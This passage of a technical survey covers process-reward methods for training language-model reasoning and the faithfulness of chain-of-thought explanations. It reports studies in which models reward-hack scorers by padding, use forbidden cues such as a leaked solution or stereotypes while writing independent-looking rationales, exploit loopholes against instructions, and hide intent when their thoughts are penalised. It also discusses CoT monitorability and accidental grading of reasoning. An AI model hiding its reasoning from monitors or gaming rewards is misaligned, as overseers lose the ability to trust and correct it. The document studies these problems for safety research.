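The reasoning score is the share of yes answers. Another reward is 1 if the policy correctly decided whether the question needed written reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The product of the three rewards makes up 90% of the total reward, and correct formatting makes up the other 10%.

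Suppose a group has one sound response that passes all three checks, one lucky response that has the right answer but passes only one check, and two wrong responses. All four use the right format and correctly decide whether to reason.

| Response | Reasoning score | Advantage with ReCode's gate | Advantage with the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 1 | +1.35 | +1.63 |
| Lucky, right answer | 1/3 | +0.58 | 0 |
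| Wrong answer | any | −0.96 | −0.82 |
| Wrong answer | any | −0.96 | −0.82 |

ReCode's gate still reinforces the lucky response, but the product doesn't. If more responses in the group were soundly reasoned, the lucky one would have a negative advantage under the product. However, the judge's mistakes do more harm under the product, because an unusual but valid solution that fails all three checks gets no more reward than a wrong answer. Shu and colleagues also converted multiple-choice questions to free-response ones, which makes lucky guesses rarer.

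They compared the product with a plain average of the same three rewards:

| Training | MathVision | LogicVista |
|---|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Average of the rewards | 46.1% | 60.7% |
| Product of the rewards | 49.4% | 63.8% |

On MMMU, a more general benchmark, the product scored 66.1% and the average 63.8%. Accuracy was therefore slightly lower than with answer-only training when the judgements were averaged, and higher when the same judgements were multiplied. The average was a weak baseline, because a wrong answer with perfect reasoning could earn two-thirds of the maximum reward, as much as a right answer whose reasoning failed every check. The differences are also small, so repeated runs would be useful.

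*SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a product as its reward in the second of its two training stages. A wrong answer earns 0. For a right answer, a judge labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversion or an error. The reward is the share of useful steps, multiplied by a penalty for each of the other four labels and by a factor that slowly shrinks as the number of steps grows. A right answer with no useful steps therefore also earns 0.

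On an 8-billion-parameter model, the second stage raised average accuracy only from 65.86% to 66.35%, but it increased the share of useful steps from 60.73% to 64.52% and shortened the average response from 6,948 tokens to 5,815. Experts compared 200 pairs of correct responses, one from SCOPE-RL and one from a policy trained with answer rewards alone, and preferred SCOPE-RL's overall in 70.5% of them. The preference was stronger for conciseness (72%) than for logical coherence (59.5%). These preferences reflect both stages of training, so they can't be attributed to the second stage alone.

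The second stage also reduced the number of problems the policy could solve. With 128 attempts at each of the 15 problems in one half of AIME 2025, the policy solved 14 after the first stage and 12 after the second.

The choice of reasoning score still matters when a gate is used. When Liu and colleagues replaced the step labels with a single overall score, accuracy was 63.98%. It was 63.33% without the length factor, 60.86% without the penalties, and 58.81% without the share of useful steps. All four variants finished below the 65.86% at which the second stage began, even though wrong answers apparently received no reward in any of them.

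### What to do when every answer is wrong

None of these gates provides a signal on questions that the policy never answers correctly. Verma warns that on a hard enough task the gate blocks the behavioural rewards almost everywhere, and suggests starting with supervised training, partial credit or easier questions.

SCOPE-RL's first stage exists for this reason. If fewer than half of the eight responses to a question are right, the policy tries a version of the question that starts with easier sub-questions whose answers are known. It earns credit for each correct sub-answer only if all the earlier ones are right, so it can't gain credit by skipping ahead and guessing a later one. This stage accounts for almost all of SCOPE-RL's gain in accuracy, since answer-only training reached 55.80%. When Liu and colleagues mixed the two stages instead of running them in order, accuracy was 60.98%.

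VeriGate instead uses a learned step scorer, but only for groups in which every answer is wrong. If a group has both right and wrong answers, Agrawal and colleagues use the ordinary GRPO advantages from the answer check. If every answer is right, they skip the update, reasoning that the policy has already solved the question.

Each step then receives credit for its own score and for the scores of all later steps in the response:

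$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in response $i$, and $S_i$ is the number of steps. VeriGate subtracts the mean of all these sums in the group and divides by their standard deviation, which gives every step its own advantage. A group of two wrong responses is enough to show how this works:

| Response | Step scores | Sums from each step onwards | Advantages |
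|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 1.9, 1.0, 0.2 | +1.57, +0.13, −1.15 |
| Y | 0.9, 0.3 | 1.2, 0.3 | +0.45, −0.99 |

Both responses open with a step that scores 0.9, but X's opening gets more credit because what follows it is better. A step may look good by itself but lead nowhere, so the later scores are extra evidence of its value.

### VeriGate's invariance result

Agrawal and colleagues prove that some kinds of score inflation can't affect VeriGate. Suppose a change in the policy's style turns every sum in a group into

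$$c'_{i,j} = a\,c_{i,j} + b$$

with $a$ greater than 0 and with the same $a$ and $b$ for every step of every response. The mean becomes $a\bar c + b$ and the standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so

$$\frac{c'_{i,j} - \bar c'}{\sigma'} = \frac{a\,(c_{i,j} - \bar c)}{a\,\sigma} = \frac{c_{i,j} - \bar c}{\sigma}$$

This kind of inflation doesn't change the advantages, so training doesn't reward it. The proof is correct but narrow, because it covers only habits that every response in the group shares. Reward hacking usually starts with a habit that only some responses have, and the responses with inflated scores then gain an advantage over the rest. The protection also isn't specific to VeriGate, since GRPO's usual normalisation already cancels uniform shifts and rescalings when each response has a single score.

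The result doesn't cover even a flat bonus on every step. If a confident tone adds 0.1 to each step score, a sum over five steps rises by 0.5, while a sum over one step rises by 0.1. Because these increases differ, the advantages change.

Extra steps are a bigger problem. Suppose one wrong response has two steps and another has six, and every step scores 0.5. The first step gets an advantage of −0.58 in the short response and +1.73 in the long one. Later steps get lower advantages only because fewer steps follow them. Cheng and colleagues blamed this kind of summing for much of the hacking they saw. The step-scoring version in *DeepSeekMath* also adds up later steps, but it normalises the scores first, so a step of average quality adds about zero. VeriGate normalises after adding, so every step with a positive score raises the sums for the steps before it.

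### VeriGate's results

The main protection therefore has to come from the gate, and the experiments bear this out. These are the averages of the six mathematics scores that Agrawal and colleagues report for their 1.5-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer reward only | 24.8% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |
| VeriGate without the gate | 21.7% |
| VeriGate with each step's own score instead of the sums | 25.3% |
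| Product of the step scores as the only reward | 10.0% |
| Product of the step scores, behind the gate | 26.7% |

Applying the gate to even a crude product of step scores raised accuracy from 10.0% to 26.7%. VeriGate's more elaborate method of assigning credit to each step added about one more percentage point.

Agrawal and colleagues describe the overall gains as about 20% for the small model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one. These figures are averages of relative improvements and correspond to about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. More than two-thirds of the small model's gain comes from one benchmark, AMC, where its score rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Dr. GRPO, a modified version of GRPO that uses no step scores, averaged 26.6%, so part of the improvement may be possible without a step scorer.

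The evidence on VeriGate's reasoning quality is weaker. Agrawal and colleagues compared VeriGate with a policy trained directly on the product of the step scores. They scored both policies' responses with the scorer used in training and with Math-Shepherd, which was not used in training. VeriGate scored much lower on the training scorer (0.20 against 0.51) but higher on Math-Shepherd (0.14 against 0.03), which shows that the comparison policy had learned to exploit the training scorer. The comparison didn't include a policy trained on answers alone, so it doesn't show that VeriGate reasons better than such a policy. Fewer than 2% of either policy's answers were right, so the scores are also weak evidence about the quality of successful reasoning.

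VeriGate is designed to help the policy find its first right answers, not to improve the reasoning behind them. Whenever a group contains a right answer, only the answer check counts and the reasoning score has no effect, so a right answer reached by luck gets the same advantage as one reached by sound reasoning.

### Using the score to choose training examples

PROF, the method that Ye and colleagues propose in *Beyond Correctness*, samples more responses than it needs and discards those whose reasoning score conflicts with the answer check. The remaining responses earn only the answer reward. PROF's consistency score for a response is

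$$r^{\text{pro}}_i = (\bar r_i - \text{penalty}) \times (\pm 1)$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the average of its step scores, and the sign is positive for a right answer and negative for a wrong one. The penalty applies to responses that consist of a single step or have too many steps. A right answer is consistent if its steps score well, and a wrong answer is consistent if they score badly.

PROF ranks right and wrong responses separately and keeps as close to an equal number of each as it can. Suppose the policy writes eight responses and PROF keeps four. Five are right, with average step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.3. Three are wrong, with 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. PROF keeps the two highest-scoring right responses (0.9 and 0.8) and the two lowest-scoring wrong ones (0.5 and 0.2). The two right responses then get +1 each and the two wrong ones −1 each, regardless of their step scores.

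Ranking right and wrong responses together would work badly. By raw consistency, the top four would all be right, so the group would be uniform and produce no update. Subtracting the average step score of 0.55 before ranking helps, but it still keeps three right responses and one wrong one. Ye and colleagues saw the same bias in training, probably because wrong responses often contain many sound steps. Ranking everything together was the worst of the filtering methods they tried.

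They also tested how well the filter finds flawed reasoning. In the sample where Claude had judged 26.28% of the right responses to be flawed, discarding the lower-scoring half of the right responses removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% if half were discarded at random. Roughly 18% of the remaining right responses would still be flawed, and the filter would have discarded about 44% of the sound ones. The filter is modest, and it works only because the policy can be trained without the discarded sound responses.

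The filter also doesn't remove lucky answers when right answers are scarce. If only one or two of the eight responses are right, PROF keeps the right ones whatever their scores, to balance the group. This happens most often on hard questions, where lucky answers probably make up a larger share of the right ones.

Ye and colleagues tested two versions. PROF-BOTH filters both right and wrong responses by score, as in the example, while PROF-POS filters only the right responses by score and selects wrong ones at random.

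| Policy | Answer reward only | PROF-POS | PROF-BOTH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The better version of PROF beat the answer reward by about two or three points for each policy, while blending the same scorer into the reward lowered accuracy for all three. Random filtering was only slightly better than ordinary GRPO, so sampling more responses and balancing the groups may explain only a small part of the gain. PROF also stayed ahead of GRPO on the 7B policy when both used the same amount of computing. With a weaker 1.5-billion-parameter scorer, PROF-POS still reached 51.0% on that policy.

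When Claude judged the trained models' answers to the test questions, it found flaws in 6% of PROF's right answers and 8% of those from answer-only training. The difference favors PROF, but two points is small compared with the judge's likely error rate. Ye and colleagues also restarted solutions from each step and found that PROF's steps led to the right answer more often, by 9.2% on MATH-500 and 37.4% on Minerva Math, though this measures a step's chance of leading to the right answer rather than whether the step is correct.

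### Which exploits survive

The rules differ most in uniform groups and in how they treat lucky answers:

| Method | Mixed groups | All answers right | All answers wrong | Lucky answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust weight | Score affects every response, with less weight if it favours wrong ones | Score decides, unless the trust weight is set to 0 | Score decides, unless the trust weight is set to 0 | Earn slightly less than sound answers |
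| Gate on right answers (ReCode, H2R, SCOPE-RL, SAIL-RL) | Score affects only right responses | Score decides | No update | Earn less than sound answers, and sometimes almost nothing if the rewards are multiplied |
| VeriGate | Answer check decides | No update | Step scores decide | Earn the same as sound answers |
| PROF | Score chooses the responses and the answer check rewards them | No update | No update | Often dropped if right answers are plentiful, kept if they are scarce |

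Even when a gate limits the reasoning reward to correct answers, a policy that has memorised an answer, or found it by a reliable shortcut, can write an attractive derivation afterwards and collect the full reward. This exploit becomes easier as the policy improves, because more groups of responses contain only correct answers, and the scorer alone ranks the responses in those groups.

In the earlier example, padding raises the reasoning score from 0.6 to 0.9. If a group has four right and four wrong responses, with half of each padded, VeriGate neither rewards nor penalises the padding, because it scores mixed groups by the answer check. ReCode's gate gives the padded right responses +1.16 and the unpadded right ones +0.82, so the policy learns to pad.

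PROF-BOTH favours padding even more. If it keeps four of these eight responses, it keeps the two padded right ones, which score highest, and the two plain wrong ones, which score lowest. Every padded response in the update then gets +1 and every plain one gets −1. PROF-POS favours padding less because, on average, it also keeps one padded wrong response. Training can therefore still favour whatever the scorer overrates, even when the score isn't part of the reward.

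In practice, Ye and colleagues saw only controlled growth in response length, perhaps because PROF penalises responses with too many steps and makes no update in uniform groups. PROF-BOTH's weak result on LLaMA may be a sign of this problem, since LLaMA's text differs from what the scorer was trained on. Ye and colleagues suggest using PROF-POS when the scorer is less reliable.

VeriGate is vulnerable on questions the policy can't solve, where long, confident nonsense can receive large advantages. A right answer ends this by making the group mixed, but a policy that has learned to write nonsense may never produce one. On DAPO-MATH, the small model initially found no right answer to about four-fifths of the questions, so the step scorer would determine the advantages for most questions at the start of training with VeriGate. A developer could combine VeriGate with a gate on right answers,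 since one acts on groups where every answer is wrong and the other on groups where every answer is right, but the combination would have the weaknesses of both.

### When the answer check is wrong

All of these methods depend on a reliable answer check. If the check accepts only one response in a group of eight, and that response is wrong, VeriGate gives it an advantage of +2.65, as ordinary GRPO would. PROF always keeps it because it is the only "right" response, and a gate like ReCode's adds a bonus for the response's reasoning. If the answer key is wrong, every correct response earns 0 under a gate that requires a right answer, while VeriGate treats the question as unsolved and passes it to the step scorer.

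Policies can also learn to cause such errors, as Cheng and colleagues found when long, repetitive responses began to pass their answer check. H2R is especially vulnerable to them because its answer check is a language model's verdict on a proof. Two of the researchers checked 20 randomly chosen verdicts and agreed with 19, which is reassuring, but the sample is too small to give a precise error rate. The same model also rates the reasoning, so a flawed but polished proof could both pass the gate and earn the bonus.

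## What rewarding good explanations does to faithfulness

A scorer that reads only the text can judge whether reasoning is valid, but not whether it is faithful. On the train question, a policy that copied the pencilled 150 could write the same working as one that did the sum, and would then get the same score.

Readers can sometimes tell from the text that an explanation is unfaithful, as when the answer doesn't follow from the working. But a clean derivation doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful, and training tends to remove the signs of unfaithfulness because tidy derivations score better.

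Checking the answer doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the policy gets questions like this right 60% of the time by working them out, while the pencilled number is always right. A scorer gives 0.9 to a tidy derivation, whether or not its answer is right, and 0.2 to a response that admits to copying. With a weight of 0.3 on the reasoning reward, the expected rewards are:

| Behaviour | Answer reward only | Plain sum | Gate on right answers |
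|---|---|---|---|
| Works it out | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Copies and admits it | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Copies and writes a derivation | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.27 |

The answer reward favours copying, but a policy that copies gets the same reward whether or not it admits to copying. Adding the reasoning reward makes hiding the copying the highest-scoring behaviour. Gating on answer correctness doesn't change this, because the copied answer is correct. A trust weight can shrink the gap of 0.21 between the last two rows but can't close it, and PROF would tend to discard the response that admits copying and keep the one that presents a derivation.

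### A forbidden solution and a stereotype

In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) tested whether real reward models create this incentive. They used two settings in which the prompt contains a helpful cue and an instruction not to use it.

In the first, Math Book, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answers multiple-choice algebra problems. The prompt includes a "math book" of three problems, two of them with solutions, and one of the solved problems is the question the model has to answer. An instruction forbids using the solutions. In the second, BiasQA, the model fills a blank in a sentence with a male or female pronoun. For example, the sentence might say that a client called a toolmaker after hearing a good review of "his" or "her" service. Here the instruction forbids relying on stereotypes about occupations.

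Two general-purpose reward models, with 27 billion and 8 billion parameters, scored the responses. They read the prompt and the full response, including the answer. In Math Book, the larger model generally scored right answers above wrong ones, but it gave lower scores to right answers that admitted using the book. When the prompt didn't include the instruction not to use the book, right answers scored well whether or not they admitted using it. So the penalty came from a sensible preference for following instructions, but the reward model could penalize only violations that were mentioned in the response.

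To find out whether the model relied on the cue, Ferreira and colleagues asked again without it. They replaced the leaked solution with one to an unrelated problem, or the occupation with a neutral word such as "person". On the train question, this would mean erasing the pencilled 150 and seeing whether the answer changed. A separate language model checked whether each response acknowledged using the cue.

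The Llama model used the forbidden solution even before further training. When it gave its single most likely response, its accuracy was 74.8% with the solution in the prompt and 56.7% without it. Only 1.6% of its responses acknowledged the solution.

### Picking the best of sixteen

Ferreira and colleagues then sampled 16 responses to each question and kept the one that the larger reward model scored highest. This shows what the reward model favours before training has changed the policy:

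| | One response | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **Math Book** | | |
| Right answers, solution in the prompt | 75.2% | 93.6% |
| Right answers, solution removed | 56.4% | 78.6% |
| Acknowledged the solution when it was there | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| **BiasQA** | | |
| Stereotyped answers, occupation in the sentence | 56.7% | 72.4% |
| Stereotyped answers, occupation removed | 49.1% | 51.5% |
| Acknowledged a stereotype when the occupation was there | 23.3% | 30.3% |

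Most of the rise from 75.2% to 93.6% probably comes from the reward model's ability to pick right answers, rather than from the policy getting away with more copying. Accuracy rose by even more when there was no solution to copy. The benefit of the leaked solution fell from 18.8 percentage points to 15.0, but there were also fewer errors left to prevent, and the solution eliminated a larger share of them, 70% in selected responses compared with 43% in single ones. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the benefit grew even in percentage points, from 11.8 to 17.5.

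The fall in acknowledgements is even weaker evidence, because with 254 test questions, one percentage point is two or three responses. The Math Book result does show that strong selection for reward did not stop the model from relying on the solution or make it more likely to disclose that it had.

BiasQA gives clearer evidence that selection can increase reliance. Without the occupation, selection barely changed the share of stereotyped answers, so nearly all of the 15.7-point rise depended on the occupation. Acknowledgements also rose, by 7 points, but that figure is less certain because the model that detected them matched human labels on only 79% of a sample of BiasQA responses, compared with 95% for Math Book.

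### Training on the reward model's preferences

The next experiment used the reward model's choices as training data. The policy wrote ten responses to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. Direct Preference Optimization then trained the policy on these pairs, making the higher-scoring response more likely and the lower-scoring one less likely. This method does not sample new responses during training.

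In seven of eight comparisons, the cue's effect on the answers grew, while its effect on acknowledgements grew by less or shrank. Ferreira and colleagues also counted unfaithful responses directly. They classified a response as unfaithful if it gave the right or stereotyped answer without acknowledging the cue, and the model answered differently without the cue.

On BiasQA, training with the larger reward model raised this share from 13.7% to 20.8%, while the smaller one left it almost unchanged at 13.2%. On Math Book, the share rose from 24.8% to 27.2% with the larger reward model and to 25.7% with the smaller one. With a majority vote over 16 sampled responses, the Math Book share rose more, from 27.2% to about 34% with either reward model, but the BiasQA share rose from 14.1% to 25.0% with one reward model and fell to 9.8% with the other. So preference training can make explanations less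 faithful, but whether it does, and by how much, depends on which explanations the reward model scores highly.

Some of these responses were probably wrongly counted as unfaithful. Before training, 24.8% of the Math Book answers were right only with the solution present, but including the solution raised accuracy by only 18.1 points, so at least 6.7% of the answers must have changed from right to wrong. Changing the prompt evidently flips some answers for reasons unrelated to copying. This matters more for the absolute rates than for comparisons between models.

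### Telling the reward model about the cue

Ferreira and colleagues propose giving the reward model the information it lacks. If removing the cue changes the answer, they add a note to the response, before it is scored, that the policy used the solution or a stereotype. The reward model can then penalise a violation that the policy did not mention.

They tried two rules for adding the sentence. The broad rule adds it whenever the original answer differs from the answer without the cue. The narrow rule also requires that the original answer is the right or stereotyped one and that the answer without the cue isn't. The narrow rule produces fewer false alarms, but applying it requires knowing which answer the cue points to.

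When the larger reward model picked the best of 16 responses, the narrow rule lowered Math Book accuracy from 93.6% to 87.5%. A drop is the goal here because the model isn't supposed to use the solution, and this drop closed 41% of the gap to the accuracy without the solution. On BiasQA, the narrow rule closed 71% of the gap. The broad rule closed 9% of the gap on Math Book and 32% on BiasQA. Adding the sentence to every response had little effect, so the benefit came from the information, not just the wording.

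These are the shares of unfaithful responses after preference training, using each model's single most likely response:

| Training | Math Book | BiasQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 13.7% |
| 27B reward model | 27.2% | 20.8% |
| 27B, broad rule | 28.3% | 10.7% |
| 27B, narrow rule | 23.6% | 12.3% |
| 8B reward model | 25.7% | 13.2% |
| 8B, broad rule | 24.5% | 8.0% |
| 8B, narrow rule | 22.8% | 7.4% |

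The remedy works well on BiasQA but only slightly in Math Book, and it works mainly by discouraging use of the cue rather than encouraging the model to acknowledge it. In the best-of-16 test, the narrow rule left acknowledgements in Math Book almost unchanged, at 1.8%. This is to be expected, because the remedy removes the advantage of hiding a violation but still penalizes a response that admits using the solution.

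Under this test, a policy can't avoid the added sentence by wording its explanation differently, because the sentence depends on what the policy answers when the cue is missing. To avoid it, the policy has to stop depending on the cue. But the test detects only reliance that changes the answer. A policy that copies 150 from the margin of an easy question would probably still answer 150 if the number were erased, so the test would miss the copying.

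Someone also has to know in advance which cue to remove and be able to remove it cleanly. That is simple for a leaked solution but much harder for a subtle bias in a long document. Ferreira and colleagues call this a core difficulty, and say their main limitation is that they evaluated in only two controlled settings. They also tried their Math Book models on 300 software questions with a similar prompt. The narrow rule reduced reliance in three of four comparisons, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

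### Explanations that help someone else

Training can also reward an explanation for being useful. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to check whether a document supports a claim. The model writes private reasoning, then a separate explanation for the user and a verdict. They call a supported claim "faithful", but the property they mean is grounding.

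The model trains with GRPO on the sum of three rewards, each 0 or 1. The first is for a correct verdict and the second is for correct formatting. For the third, a weaker model (an untuned 8-billion-parameter Llama) reads the document, the claim and the explanation, then gives its own verdict. The third reward is 1 if that verdict is correct. This is an improvement on a scorer that rewards good writing, because an explanation that persuades the weaker model of a wrong verdict gets 0.

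Without this reward, GPT-4.1's average rating of the explanations for readability, helpfulness and informativeness fell from 90.4 to 84.7 out of 100. The average detection score also fell, from 86.4 to 85.7, so the reward improved the explanations without making the verdicts worse. People also compared 120 of the explanations with GPT-4o's. They found the trained model's more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%, but more often preferred GPT-4o's for readability. That comparison involves the whole training method, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the explanation reward.

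An explanation could earn the full reward just by asserting the right verdict. The weaker model's detection score is only 56.3 on its own, so it might adopt any verdict that the explanation states with confidence. The explanation reward would then duplicate the answer reward. The higher ratings suggest that training did more than teach the model to assert the right verdict, but GPT-4.1 judged only the explanations of correct verdicts, and its three criteria describe how an explanation reads.

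None of these measurements shows what caused the verdict. The model writes its explanation before its verdict, but that order doesn't prove the verdict depends on the explanation, as Yu and colleagues found with reasoning and answers. A direct test would be to delete the sentence the explanation cites and check whether the verdict changes. Until someone does that, a good explanation from this model is evidence about the document but provides little evidence about the model.

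For many users, an explanation they can check is enough. Someone checking a summary wants to know which sentence in the source contradicts it. They can look that sentence up, and if it does contradict the summary, it hardly matters to them how the model found it.

### The case for leaving reasoning text alone

Overseers also read a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations, argues that models that think in human language offer a unique opportunity to monitor them this way. It acknowledges that monitoring will miss some misbehaviour and warns that the opportunity may be fragile.

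The argument against rewarding reasoning follows from the first column of the table at the start of this section. When only the answer is rewarded, a policy loses nothing by writing "there is a 150 pencilled next to the timetable", but once the text also affects the reward, the policy gains by leaving that out. Penalising bad reasoning has the same flaw as rewarding good reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" leaves most of the misbehaviour in place and makes models hide their intent.

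On this view, a model's messy or flawed reasoning is worth keeping, because training the model to write clean, valid derivations may make the text more pleasant to read but less informative about the model.

The leading laboratories largely accept the concern. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes an industry-wide worry that changes in training procedures, data or scale could make reasoning less informative to monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its GPT-6 Astra model, calls preserving monitorability "a core goal" of the company's research programme.

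Developers have sometimes exposed reasoning to the reward signal by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* recounts Anthropic's report that a technical error let the reward function see about 8% of the reasoning texts during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier, smaller error had already affected Opus 4.6. OpenAI built a system to look for similar problems and found that in some training runs, the models that graded responses could also read the reasoning.

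*A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, examines OpenAI's evidence that accidentally grading its models' reasoning during training did little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and a measure of how much monitors could infer from the reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI had asked Redwood for comments. The reviewer mostly agrees with the company and estimates that the evidence removes about 80% of the added concern about deploying the models.

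The remaining concern is that the grading might have suppressed rare statements. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the responses. Suppose that one in a thousand of those mentioned a dangerous goal, and that the grader marked down only the ones that did. It would then have marked down about 15 responses in a million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake). Neither of OpenAI's measurements would detect so small an effect, but training runs are so large that the policy might still learn to stop mentioning the goal. The reviewer puts the chance that the training suppressed anything of this kind at perhaps 3%, but the example shows how hard it is to establish that a little grading is harmless.

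### Why leaving it alone may not be enough

A ban on grading reasoning removes only one source of pressure. According to the same review, rewards for a model's outputs can also affect its reasoning, and a new model trained on an older model's outputs may inherit uninformative reasoning. Either effect could matter more than a small amount of accidental grading.

Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, describe another possible source of unfaithful reasoning. They trained models on programming tasks with known loopholes and told them not to exploit the loopholes, but the models learned to do so anyway. The reasoning matched what the model did in a run without a penalty for drifting from the reference model, but not in a run with the penalty. One run of each kind can't establish that the penalty was the cause. If it was, unfaithful reasoning can come from a routine part of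 GRPO that isn't meant to affect the quality of explanations.

OpenAI has tried to keep its models' reasoning informative to monitors, but its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that monitors generally learn less from this model's reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In some of the tests, OpenAI changes the task, for instance by adding a hint, and asks a monitor whether the change influenced the answer. Most of the overall decline comes from shorter reasoning that leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, and much of the gap closes when the two models' reasoning is equally long.

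The gap doesn't close in two of the test sets, where the change shifts Astra's answers but its reasoning gives what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". This is the Math Book pattern in a frontier model, although these tests can't show whether any reward for reasoning contributed to it. On one of the two sets, which consists of health questions, Astra's final answers cite the added cue more often than its predecessor's do. A model's final answers can evidently become more candid while its reasoning becomes less informative.

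### Rewarding the part that users read

The case for rewarding reasoning is strongest when readers can check the text themselves. A proof's value depends only on its argument, not on how the prover thought of it. A student who asks for a worked solution also needs valid steps, and not rewarding them would give up modest gains in validity like those Ye and colleagues found with PROF.

The case for rewarding good explanations is weakest when the reader wants to know why the model reached its answer. In Jacovi and Goldberg's courtroom example, an explanation could describe the defendant's record accurately and still hide that the system predicted reoffending from a postcode. Training the system to write better explanations would make the judge more confident without making the explanations more faithful to how the system made its prediction.

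Developers can partly satisfy both overseers and users by separating the reasoning from the explanation, as Si and colleagues did. The model reasons first, without any score for how the reasoning reads, and then writes an explanation that earns a reward. Overseers read the reasoning and users read the explanation. The separation isn't complete, because GRPO normally gives every token in a response the same advantage, so a reward for the explanation also reinforces the reasoning before it.

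Si and colleagues' results also suggest why a developer would want separate texts for a model's private reasoning and its explanation. GPT-4.1 rated their model's private reasoning at 75.5 and its explanations at 90.4. Training the reasoning to score as high as the explanations would have made it easier to read, but might have made it less useful to an overseer. The explanation would still need to be tested, for example by removing the cue, before a user could treat it as an account of how the model decided. In principle, a reward could depend on such a test instead of on how the explanation reads.

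## Rewards that target faithfulness directly

A reward can be based on removing a cue, asking the model again, and comparing the result with its explanation. On the train question, the explanation earns the reward for mentioning the pencilled 150 if erasing that number changes the answer, and for leaving it out if the answer stays the same.

This removes the incentive to hide copying. Suppose the success rates are the same as before, 60% for working out the answer and 100% for copying it, and the new reward has a weight of 0.3. Copying and admitting it then earns 1.30, copying behind a derivation earns 1.00, and honestly working out the answer earns 0.90. Copying still earns more than working out the answer because the answer check rewards it.

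Any single test of faithfulness is still a proxy, and a policy may learn to pass it without becoming more faithful in other ways. The most informative results therefore come from tests that were not used in the reward.

### Naming the word that changed the decision

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, used almost exactly this reward on two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They inserted either a neutral word or somebody's opinion about the answer into each question. In their illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to say whether the motive was to be helpful or to take credit. If the word "secretly" switches the model's choice to taking credit, a faithful explanation should mention that word. The reward is

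$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } M = I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $I$ is 1 if the insertion changed the decision and $M$ is 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion. The insertion changed the decision in half of the examples, so a policy that always mentioned it, or never did, would earn the reward only half the time.

The model makes its decision first and explains it afterwards, and GRPO trains only the explanation. The main measure is the correlation between mention ($M$) and influence ($I$). It is 0 if the model follows a fixed habit, such as always mentioning the word, and 1 if mention and influence always match. For neutral words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. If the explanations mentioned the word about half the time, a correlation of 0.536 would mean that mention and influence matched in about 77% of cases.

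For opinions, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607, but it gives the same two figures for a different training method, so one pair may be a mistake. That other method used supervised training to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. They learned to do this quite well, but their explanations often still said that the inserted word had made no difference.

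The improvement from the reward carried over to question sets that Cheah and colleagues had kept out of training, but mostly not to the other type of insertion. After training on neutral words, Llama reached a correlation of 0.178 on opinions. Training on opinions didn't help with neutral words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer. This may be because the models had partly learned which words usually change an answer. That makes explanations more accurate, but it won't help with an unfamiliar kind of influence.

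The labels may also become outdated during training. Cheah and colleagues determined $I$ only once, from the original model's decisions. As training changes the model, the reward may keep favouring accurate explanations of decisions that the model would no longer make. The paper is inconsistent about whether the final evaluation used the trained model's decisions or the original ones. If it used the original ones, the scores are much weaker evidence about the trained model.

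### Letting another model predict the answer

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward the reasoning itself and recompute the policy's behaviour throughout training. They add a cue to a two-option question, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a code comment that marks one option as correct. A second model, the simulator, uses the question and the policy's reasoning and answer to predict what the policy would answer without the cue. The reasoning passes if the prediction is right. For example, if the policy writes that it is deferring to the professor, the simulator can infer that the policy would otherwise have chosen the other option.

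When the reasoning fails the simulator's test, the original model rewrites it to state the cue's influence, with up to ten attempts to pass. Training then makes the successful text more likely and the failed text less likely. This is closer to learning from corrected examples than to GRPO, although Hase and Potts also tried ordinary reinforcement learning with the same test.

Hase and Potts give a weight of 5 to examples where seeing the reasoning changes whether the simulator is right. This extra weight also encourages the policy to be swayed by cues. Given only the answer, the simulator usually predicts as if the cue made no difference, so the reasoning can correct it only when the cue did make a difference. Hase and Potts found that weights above 5 could make cues more influential, while a weight of 5 kept the cues' influence roughly constant in large models.

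They measured success with a score that penalises both missed influence and false alarms:

$$\text{score} = \sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers caught} \times \text{share of other answers left alone}}$$

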